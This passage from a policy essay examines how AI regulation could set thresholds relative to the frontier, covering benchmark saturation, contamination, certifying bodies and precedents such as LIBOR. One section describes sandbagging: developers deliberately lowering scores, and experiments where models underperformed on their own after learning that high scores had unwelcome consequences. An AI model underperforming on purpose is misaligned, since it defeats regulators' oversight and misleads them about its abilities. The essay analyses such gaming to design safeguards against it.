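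Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore let the regulator lower the ceiling. If 5% of the reference answers on each of the four benchmarks were wrong, the highest honest combined score would fall considerably, from 4.90 to about 4.39. To set the ceiling, the regulator would have to find the errors, and checking hundreds of hard science questions takes experts a long time.

Contamination is the opposite problem. A model trained on the test questions can score well by remembering the answers. Developers sometimes train on the questions deliberately, but it can also happen by accident, because they collect training text from the internet, where public benchmarks circulate. Contamination and wrong answers in the key can also help reveal each other. If a model scores 100% on a test whose key contains ten wrong answers, it has given all ten, which is very unlikely unless it has seen the key.

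Hidden questions are the usual remedy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports top scores only on its semi-private and private puzzles, to reduce the risk that models have trained on them. In the official set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public puzzles and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The gap might be due to earlier exposure to the public puzzles or to a difference in difficulty.

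Keeping questions hidden is hard with closed models, which run on their developers' computers. A tester has to send the questions there, and the developer could in principle record them. A law could prohibit such recording, or require developers to run official tests on machines that keep no records.

Hidden questions also conflict with another aim of the EU proposal. Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks to be public if providers are to assess their own models, though they would allow hidden test sets as a check. Vanschoren notes that the AILuminate safety tests mix public and private prompts to prevent gaming. A regulator could do the same and investigate any model that does much better on the public half, but this would detect only fairly large effects. With 200 questions in each half and a model that scores about 90%, chance alone often produces a gap of three points and occasionally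 one of six. If the legal margin is five points, contamination could move a model across it without producing a suspicious gap.

### When a low score is worth having

Hidden questions don't stop a developer from scoring badly on purpose to avoid legal duties.

Developers are most tempted to lower a model's score when it is near the line. Among the five invented models, B led with 91 and C scored 90, and the line was five points below the leader, at 86. If B's developer lowered its score to escape the rule, C would become the leader and the line would fall to 85, so B would have to lose more than six points. A scored exactly 86, so one more wrong answer would exempt it.

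The screening stage in the EU proposal makes it easier for a developer to understate a model's ability. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro skips all the other tests, so its developer has to lower only one score on purpose. GPT-4o scored 73.5% and would have needed to score about nine points lower to skip them.

A developer can make a model score below its ability in two ways. The first is to leave the model alone and test it badly, which Hobbhahn and colleagues call underelicitation. Changing one effort setting was enough to lower GPT-6 Astra's standard score on ARC-AGI-3 by 45 points. The second is to change the model itself. In laboratory experiments, researchers have used instructions and further training to make language models do badly on chosen subjects while doing well on others. In some experiments, models have underperformed without being told to, after reading that a high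 score would have unwelcome consequences.

Hobbhahn and colleagues answer that low scores damage a developer's reputation. That should restrain a company that advertises its model as the best. It restrains a company just above the line less, because that company could score badly on the official tests and advertise its results on others. It does not restrain developers when they test unreleased models, which have no customers.

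Their other safeguard is official re-testing. If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods the developer claims to have used, the regulator's result counts. This would catch a developer that ran the test carelessly or lied about the score, but not one that openly chose a poor set-up, because the regulator would get the same poor result. Under that rule, 62.7% could stand as GPT-6 Astra's official score even after the regulator had obtained 99.9% with a different method. The regulator should be free to use any set-up that the developer offers to customers.

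Re-testing doesn't reveal a model that its developer has trained to do badly either, because such a model scores badly no matter who tests it. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect it. A model that is excellent at science and programming but poor at MMLU-Pro would look odd. However, models whose scores haven't been manipulated also have uneven profiles, so an odd pattern justifies an investigation but isn't proof by itself.

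### Replacing benchmarks every six months

ARC-AGI-3 suggests that replacing saturated benchmarks every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend, may be too slow. When a regulator could have adopted it in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, so it separated them no better than a saturated test would. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% in the adapted set-up. That set-up became useful and then saturated between two reviews, although the standard set-up lasted longer.

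Its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, which uses still puzzles instead of games, also lasted longer. Faisal reports that the winning score in its annual competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a model to come up with new ideas.

So replacing a test changes what it measures as well as how hard it is. ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a model can find the pattern in a picture, ARC-AGI-3 tests whether it can explore an unfamiliar game, and ARC-AGI-4 will test invention. A company could lead on one version and trail on the next even if its models' abilities had not changed relative to its competitors'.

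A regulator can keep some continuity by putting old and new tests on a common scale, as Epoch's index does. This works if enough models take both tests and get middling scores on each. It works badly if the old test is already saturated. On a 200-question benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, one more correct answer corresponds to about 0.1 points of capability on Epoch's scale if it raises a score from 50% to 50.5%, but 3.3 points, or about two months of progress, if it raises a score from 99% to 99.5%. The regulator therefore has to introduce the new test while the old one still works, before it meets the formal definition of saturation.

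### Measures without a maximum

Another way to avoid saturation is to use a measure with no maximum. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it, and most of the tasks are in software. A model with an eight-hour horizon can handle tasks twice as long as a model with a four-hour horizon can. A law could cover every model whose horizon is at least half the leader's, and that threshold would mean the same thing each year.

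The scale has no maximum, but METR's tasks only go up to a certain length. If the leading model completes most of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any task METR has tested, and estimating it requires extending a curve beyond the data. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours, there are ten of them, and the odds of success halve whenever the length doubles. A model that completes eight has odds of four to one at 16 hours, so its horizon is 4 × 16 = 64 hours. The estimate would be 37 hours if it completed seven and 144 hours if it completed nine. One task more or less therefore changes the estimate by about a factor of two, which is the full distance the rule uses.

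METR can fix this only by adding tasks that the best models often fail. For current models, those tasks take people many hours or days, and someone has to pay experts to complete each one. Software tasks with a clear right answer are also a narrow sample of what a general model does, and a model's horizon may be much shorter for work that is harder to check.

Ratings based on comparisons have no maximum either. In some tests, a judge compares finished pieces of work, such as reports, and the results are used to calculate ratings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 was still ahead of the newer Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, which are tests of this kind. Fable 5.2 had made large gains on other benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index, where he thought the improvement showed that it could do tasks that were previously impossible. In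 comparison-based tests, however, two models will get similar ratings once the judge can no longer tell whose work is better.

### The day a benchmark changes

Suppose a law uses the plain average of four benchmarks and covers every model within five points of the leader. P and Q are invented models. On 30 June, the fourth benchmark is nearly saturated, and the regulator replaces it the next day with a harder one.

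| Model | First three benchmarks | Old fourth benchmark | Old average | New fourth benchmark | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 98, 98, 98 | 98 | 98 | 60 | 88.5 |
| Q | 96, 95, 96 | 97 | 96 | 35 | 80.5 |

On 30 June the line is at 93, and the law covers both models. On 1 July it is at 83.5, and Q is exempt. If the regulator forgot to recalculate the line and left it at 93, even P, the best model in the world, would be exempt.

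The same problem affects a line based on a reference model, such as GPT-4o in the worked example. The regulator would have to run the reference model on the new benchmark, which is impossible if its developer has withdrawn it. A law of this kind should require developers to keep reference models available for testing.

Exempting Q may well be correct, since the new benchmark shows how far behind Q was and the old one was too easy to show it. But Q's developer has done nothing to earn the exemption, and a different new benchmark could just as suddenly impose duties on a company that had been below the threshold. Statisticians face a similar problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index. They usually price both baskets for an overlapping period and use the overlap to join the two series.

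A regulator could likewise publish results on both sets of benchmarks for one review period, keep using the old set to decide who is covered, and switch to the new set at the end. Every company would then have six months' notice, but those six months would use up the entire useful life of a benchmark that lasted as long as ARC-AGI-3 did in the adapted set-up.

Using more benchmarks reduces the problem. Replacing one of four benchmarks changes a quarter of the score, while replacing one of 40 changes only a fortieth. If the 40 vary in difficulty, some will always separate the leading models. The regulator can also add new benchmarks gradually before it removes old ones. However, testing would cost much more.

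## Which body could certify the reference point

Once a law specifies a measure and a test set-up, a certifying body still has to publish the resulting value of R(t), perhaps every quarter. Companies would gain or lose legal duties based on that value.

The certifying body needs confidential data, because most leading closed models have no published compute figure. It also needs the power to demand that data, since a company just above the line gains by withholding it. Its staff must be skilled enough to test a model properly and independent of the companies they test. It must work quickly, because a certificate that takes a quarter to prepare is noticeably out of date when it appears. Companies need a way to appeal, but the certified value should stay in force during an appeal so that one company can't block updates to the line for everyone.

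| Candidate | Confidential data | Testing skill | Independence from developers | Speed | Power to compel | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | yes, for models on the EU market | small team | strong | untried | strong | EU courts |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | by agreement | strong | fairly strong | one to five weeks per model | none of its own | none |
| UK AI Security Institute | by agreement | strong | fairly strong | similar | none of its own | none |
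| Private measurers such as Epoch AI | little | strong | depends on funding | days to weeks | none | none |
| Independent auditors | yes, from their clients | few qualified firms | weak if the client chooses and pays | often annual | only through a law or contract | depends on the law |
| Industry body | from members, if they agree | strong | weak | potentially fast | members only | internal |
| International monitoring body | depends on a treaty | not yet built | depends on its design | slow to set up | depends on a treaty | depends on a treaty |

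### The government testers

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin, explains that since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office can also fine a provider for giving inaccurate information, which is especially useful when a competitor's duties depend on that information. A company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, though a judgment often takes more than a year.

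The Office's weakness is its small size. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The 60 outside experts on the scientific panel can advise but are not a testing laboratory. The Office also prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if these fail, which suits ordinary supervision better than a quarterly deadline. The AI Act also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Office probably has no authority over a model that a company uses only inside its American offices.

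The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing office in the US Commerce Department, has more practical experience. It finished its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, 36 days after release. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 took 22 days, and a preliminary study of Kimi K3 took seven. American developers also let CAISI test versions of their models with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. But this access depends on agreements with the developers, and Congress has not given CAISI a permanent legal basis.

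A draft House bill would give the Center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, let it pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale, and let it collect fees from large developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Representative Trahan. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that at this level of funding the main constraint is a shortage of experts, more than computing power. Most such experts have worked at the leading laboratories, so Khan wants rules on recusal and cooling-off periods. The fees are less worrying than a private contract would be, because a developer that dislikes the Center's findings cannot take its money to a different regulator.

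The Center is more exposed to politics than to developers. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary re-established it as CAISI. NIST, its parent agency, now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to officials there. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move may improve coordination, but the people who would measure the frontier would then work alongside those who decide how to respond to it.

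The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has similar skills and no power of its own to compel developers. It would be a good second laboratory that could repeat another body's tests.

### How the US Center measured the gap

The Center already publishes evaluations similar to those a certifying body would have to publish. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

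The method uses the same kind of formula as Epoch's index, but applies it to individual tasks instead of average benchmark scores and assumes one slope for all of them. The Center converts each model's capability into points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. It gives the five fields equal weight and divides each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. The table shows the combined result and five of the nine tests.

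| Model | Capability (points) | Cybersecurity puzzles | PortBench (software) | ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | SMT 2025 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 71% | 78% | 79% | 96% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 46% | 60% | 63% | 91% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 32% | 44% | 46% | 90% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 32% | 41% | no result | 87% | 92% |

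DeepSeek V4 Pro was 460 points behind GPT-5.5, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times higher. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. To convert the gap into months, the Center looked for an American model of similar capability and found GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. A law covering every model within six months of the leader would therefore apply to V4 Pro on DeepSeek's figures but exempt it on the Center's. Under such a law, though, DeepSeek might have chosen benchmarks that made the model look weaker, to avoid being covered.

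Most of the disagreement comes from three tests that DeepSeek did not report: the cybersecurity puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Its model was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on these. On the five science and mathematics tests, it was ahead on four and at most a point behind on the fifth. The Center keeps PortBench private and used a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so models are less likely to have trained on the questions, but DeepSeek cannot repeat those two tests to dispute the results. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning among the nine, so it had about a fifth of the weight. The cybersecurity puzzles had about the same weight, and the Center estimated DeepSeek's score on them from a subset of the tasks.

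I would not read this as rigging, and neither should a court.

The Center committed to its benchmarks in advance, ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to check for configuration errors. Still, an evaluator could reasonably have given more weight to science and mathematics, and would have found a smaller gap.

The choice of American comparison models also matters. In late 2025, CAISI compared Kimi K2 Thinking with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Kimi trailed GPT-5 by 33 points on one cybersecurity test and 7 on a software test, and beat it by one point on a mathematics test. CAISI called GPT-5 and Opus 4 older models, so the comparison gives only a minimum for Kimi's distance from the frontier. No Google model appears in CAISI's results tables for Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2.

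In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with leading American models without naming them. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. The American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and the American models 28.5. The evaluators had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, they could run only some of their tests on it, and they based its overall cyber estimate on ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone. That is reasonable for an early warning, but a legal certificate would have to name the leading models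 so that outsiders could check it.

The length of the gap also depends on the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, level with a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one on cybersecurity. UK AISI found the same four-month gap on its narrow cyber tasks, but on another measure the nearest equivalent was Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months old. Small details of the set-up also affected the scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that the developer recommends. Its ExploitBench score was 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one two weeks later, a difference well outside the stated error of 0.9 points.

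The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the Center probably has a political agenda. It read the DeepSeek results as showing a widening gap, but pointed out that the gap on Artificial Analysis's index had stayed roughly constant. The two findings may be compatible, since the Center describes the usual American lead as roughly eight months, and a constant lag in months becomes a growing gap in points if progress speeds up. But the suspicion is reasonable in principle. An American agency that measures Chinese models answers to a government that would like to hear that America is winning, and under an indexed trigger a larger gap would exempt the Chinese models.

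Private figures for a later Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, give a politician just as much choice about which accurate figure to quote. In October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model had passed GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index. In December, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it had matched an American model's level within 93 days but was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the same index.

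### Private measurers, auditors and industry bodies

Private measurers work quickly and publish much of their method, but they need money, and some of it comes from AI companies. Google DeepMind paid for the paper behind Epoch's index. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a certifying body would need to be free of such doubts.

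Commercial measurers may have conflicts of interest. Arena sells evaluation services to developers that it also ranks. Artificial Analysis writes tests as well as running them. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists ten tests behind the company's main index, five of which have the company's initials in their names. METR has a stricter policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. A law that relied on a private measurer should at least bar such payments and require public disclosure of every funder and of anyone who has seen the questions.

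American law also limits what a private organisation may decide. The levy that telephone companies pay towards universal service is a workable model. A private non-profit company prepares the financial projections each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission uses them to set the rate. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement, partly because the Commission makes the final decision. Epoch could calculate a draft value of R(t), and a public agency could check and adopt it.

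Auditors would see more than Epoch does, because their clients give them access to internal records. The usual problem is that the client chooses and pays the auditor. Khan mentions rotation and independent selection as remedies. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) illustrates a partial remedy. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation, but the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. These terms protect that report, but Concordia still has an interest in being hired again.

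The draft House bill would have the Center license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or use obsolete methods. Khan doubts this is worth the trouble when there are only about five frontier developers. Licensed private assessors make sense when there is too much work for the government, but with so few developers, government staff might start sooner and be harder to influence. This argument is even stronger for the reference point, which requires a handful of figures each quarter and no judgment about whether a company's safety plan is adequate.

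An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum has access to the best engineers, and could perhaps collect figures that its members would not give to a government. But every member has an interest in where the reference point is set. Khan's warning about benchmarks applies here: "A neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime." Competitors that pool confidential plans may also break competition law.

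The remaining candidate is an international authority, which does not exist yet. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested creating one for the most powerful AI projects, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. Such a body could examine American and Chinese models on equal terms, which no national agency can do. It would need a treaty that both countries accept, and they would have to let foreign inspectors examine some of their most valuable technology. The existing International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science has no inspectors, but it publishes shared testing practices, which would help national certifiers reach comparable results.

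### Japan's Top Runner standards

Japan's Top Runner programme is a precedent for tying legal requirements to a measured best. Since 1999, it has based energy standards for cars, refrigerators, air conditioners and other products on the most efficient model on sale. Officials take that model's efficiency, allow for expected technical progress, and set a target for a date usually three to ten years away. Each manufacturer must meet the target on average across the products it ships in a category, so it can still sell some that fall short.

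Manufacturers supply most of the data, using standard test methods. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry sets the targets for appliances on the advice of committees that include academics, consumer representatives and industry. The committees can disregard a record-holding product that depends on unusual technology, as they did with hybrid cars for the 2015 fuel-economy standard.

The programme had trouble with its tests and with false data. Refrigerators improved by about 55% between 1998 and 2004, compared with the 30% or so that officials had expected. But the test did not reflect how refrigerators work in a real kitchen, and when Japan revised it in 2006, the stated electricity use of some models rose to several times the old figure. In 2016 Mitsubishi Motors admitted that it had given the authorities misleading road-resistance figures for about 625,000 small cars, which made their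 fuel economy look better. Nissan, which sold most of those cars under its own brand, had noticed the discrepancy.

The refrigerator case shows the risk for AI of official test set-ups that differ from what customers use, as the standard set-up for ARC-AGI-3 does. The Mitsubishi case suggests letting competitors report suspicious figures, but Nissan could test the cars itself, whereas a rival AI company can test a model only after its release. The long notice period would not work for AI, because a target based on today's best model would be far behind the frontier in three years. The power to leave out a record holder that is an outlier is worth copying if officials publish their reasons.

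### The best-performing 12%

The US Clean Air Act compares existing factories with a group of leaders instead of a single one. Under the 1990 amendments, existing factories that emit hazardous pollutants must do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12% of sources in their category. If the category has fewer than 30 sources, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the best five. New factories must match the best similar source.

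The factories supply the emissions data, and the EPA can compel them to. The agency calculates the standard, publishes a draft for comment, and defends the standard in court if anyone sues. Comments have caught errors. In 2011 the EPA loosened a proposed mercury limit for power plants from 1.0 to 1.2 pounds per trillion British thermal units after outsiders found a unit conversion mistake.

The statute leaves room for argument over which sources count. The 12% is a share of the sources "for which the Administrator has emissions information", so the result depends on which sources the agency has examined. Litigation has also been slow. The EPA issued a standard for brick factories in 2003, and a federal court struck it down in 2007 because the agency had calculated the minimum standard wrongly. The EPA issued a replacement in 2015. Many brick makers had already bought equipment to meet the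 rejected standard.

An average would make an AI reference point less sensitive to one bad figure. The training runs of the five invented models from the first section average about 1.9×10^26 FLOP. If A's true compute were three times the estimate, the largest run would triple, but the average would rise by a factor of only 2.1. A geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, would rise by a factor of 1.25. However, the reference point would no longer describe the most advanced model, so the legislature would have to choose a shorter distance to keep the line in the same place.

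The Clean Air Act also excludes from the 12% any source that first reached the strictest emission level within 18 months before the rule was proposed or 30 months before it was finalized, whichever is later. An AI law could similarly exclude new records for a few months, giving the certifying body time to verify them before they changed the threshold for anyone else.

### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was an interest rate at which large banks could supposedly borrow from one another. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, including ordinary mortgages, used it. Every working day, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it thought it could borrow. For a panel of 16 banks, the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other eight. The British Bankers' Association, the banks' own trade body, ran LIBOR.

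A single bank could still move the rate even though the calculation dropped the highest and lowest answers. Suppose the 16 answers ran from 3.01% to 3.16% in steps of 0.01. The middle eight average 3.085%. If the bank with the highest answer submits 3.00% instead, its answer is still discarded, but the middle eight now run from 3.04% to 3.11% and their average falls to 3.075%. On a three-month contract for $10 billion, that drop is worth $250,000.

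Traders asked their colleagues for submissions that suited their trades, and during the financial crisis some banks also understated their borrowing costs to look healthier. Barclays paid about $450 million in penalties in June 2012, and other banks paid billions more. After an official review that year, Britain made it a crime to mislead the market through false submissions, and put both the submitters and the administrator under the financial regulator. A new administrator replaced the trade association in 2014. Banks had to base their submissions on real transactions, and could use judgement only when there were none. The administrator also waited three months to publish each bank's submissions, so banks had less reason to worry about how they looked.

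These reforms could not fix the lack of real transactions. For one combination of currency and loan period, the regulator found just 15 suitable transactions in all of 2016, though about a dozen banks had submitted a rate every day. Banks also no longer wanted to take part. In 2017 the regulator announced that it would stop persuading or compelling them after 2021, and the last dollar panel closed in June 2023. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes the main replacement for the dollar rate, which is based on about a trillion dollars or more of actual overnight loans each day. Congress had to pass a law in 2022 to rescue old contracts that included no replacement rate.

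A compute-based reference point is better than LIBOR in one way, because a training run is a past event that leaves records, while a bank's LIBOR submission was often a guess about a loan that never happened. It is worse in another, because a single bank could move the LIBOR average only slightly, while the company with the largest run sets R(t) by itself. An AI law could copy the order of evidence from the LIBOR reforms, using inspected hardware logs where they exist, then signed declarations, and outside estimates last. It should also make false declarations a serious offence, keep trade associations out of the certifying role, and name a fallback for when the measure stops working.

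### When two authorities certify different frontiers

The EU and the United States could easily publish different values of R(t) without either making a mistake. The American developer of F, one of the invented models, trained it with 2×10^27 FLOP and has not released it. Suppose the EU counts only models on its market and the United States counts F. With a distance rule of one order of magnitude, the EU's line is at 5×10^25 FLOP and covers A, B and C, while the American line is at 2×10^26 FLOP and covers A, B and F.

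C's developer has duties in Europe and none in America. It can obey both laws by following the European one, and if it sells the same product everywhere, it may well apply the same safety plan everywhere. Companies active in both markets would then often follow the lower threshold. That is an extra burden, though companies already face it under fixed thresholds, since the EU's is a tenth of the American states'. Maldonado expects the legal definitions to diverge further.

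Disputes about evidence would be more awkward. C's developer could show the Commission the American certificate and argue that its model is nowhere near the frontier. The Commission could answer that F is not on the European market, but it would then have trouble defending its own figure as a measurement of the most advanced model in existence. If the United States kept F's details secret, the Commission could not check the American figure. And if the two authorities used test scores, each could pick benchmarks that put its own companies on the favorable side of the threshold.

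Two honest ways of counting operations typically differ by a factor of 1.4, so the authorities could agree to treat values that close as equal. They should investigate a difference as large as the factor of four in the example, because it means that they are counting different models or that one of them has missed something. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows that two governments can share this kind of work, at least when the model comes from a third country.

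The EU and the United States could also agree on a common list of models, with a measured value for each, and still disagree about policy. Each would decide which models count and how far below the reference point its law applies. C's developer might still have duties in only one of the two markets, but it could see why from the statutes.
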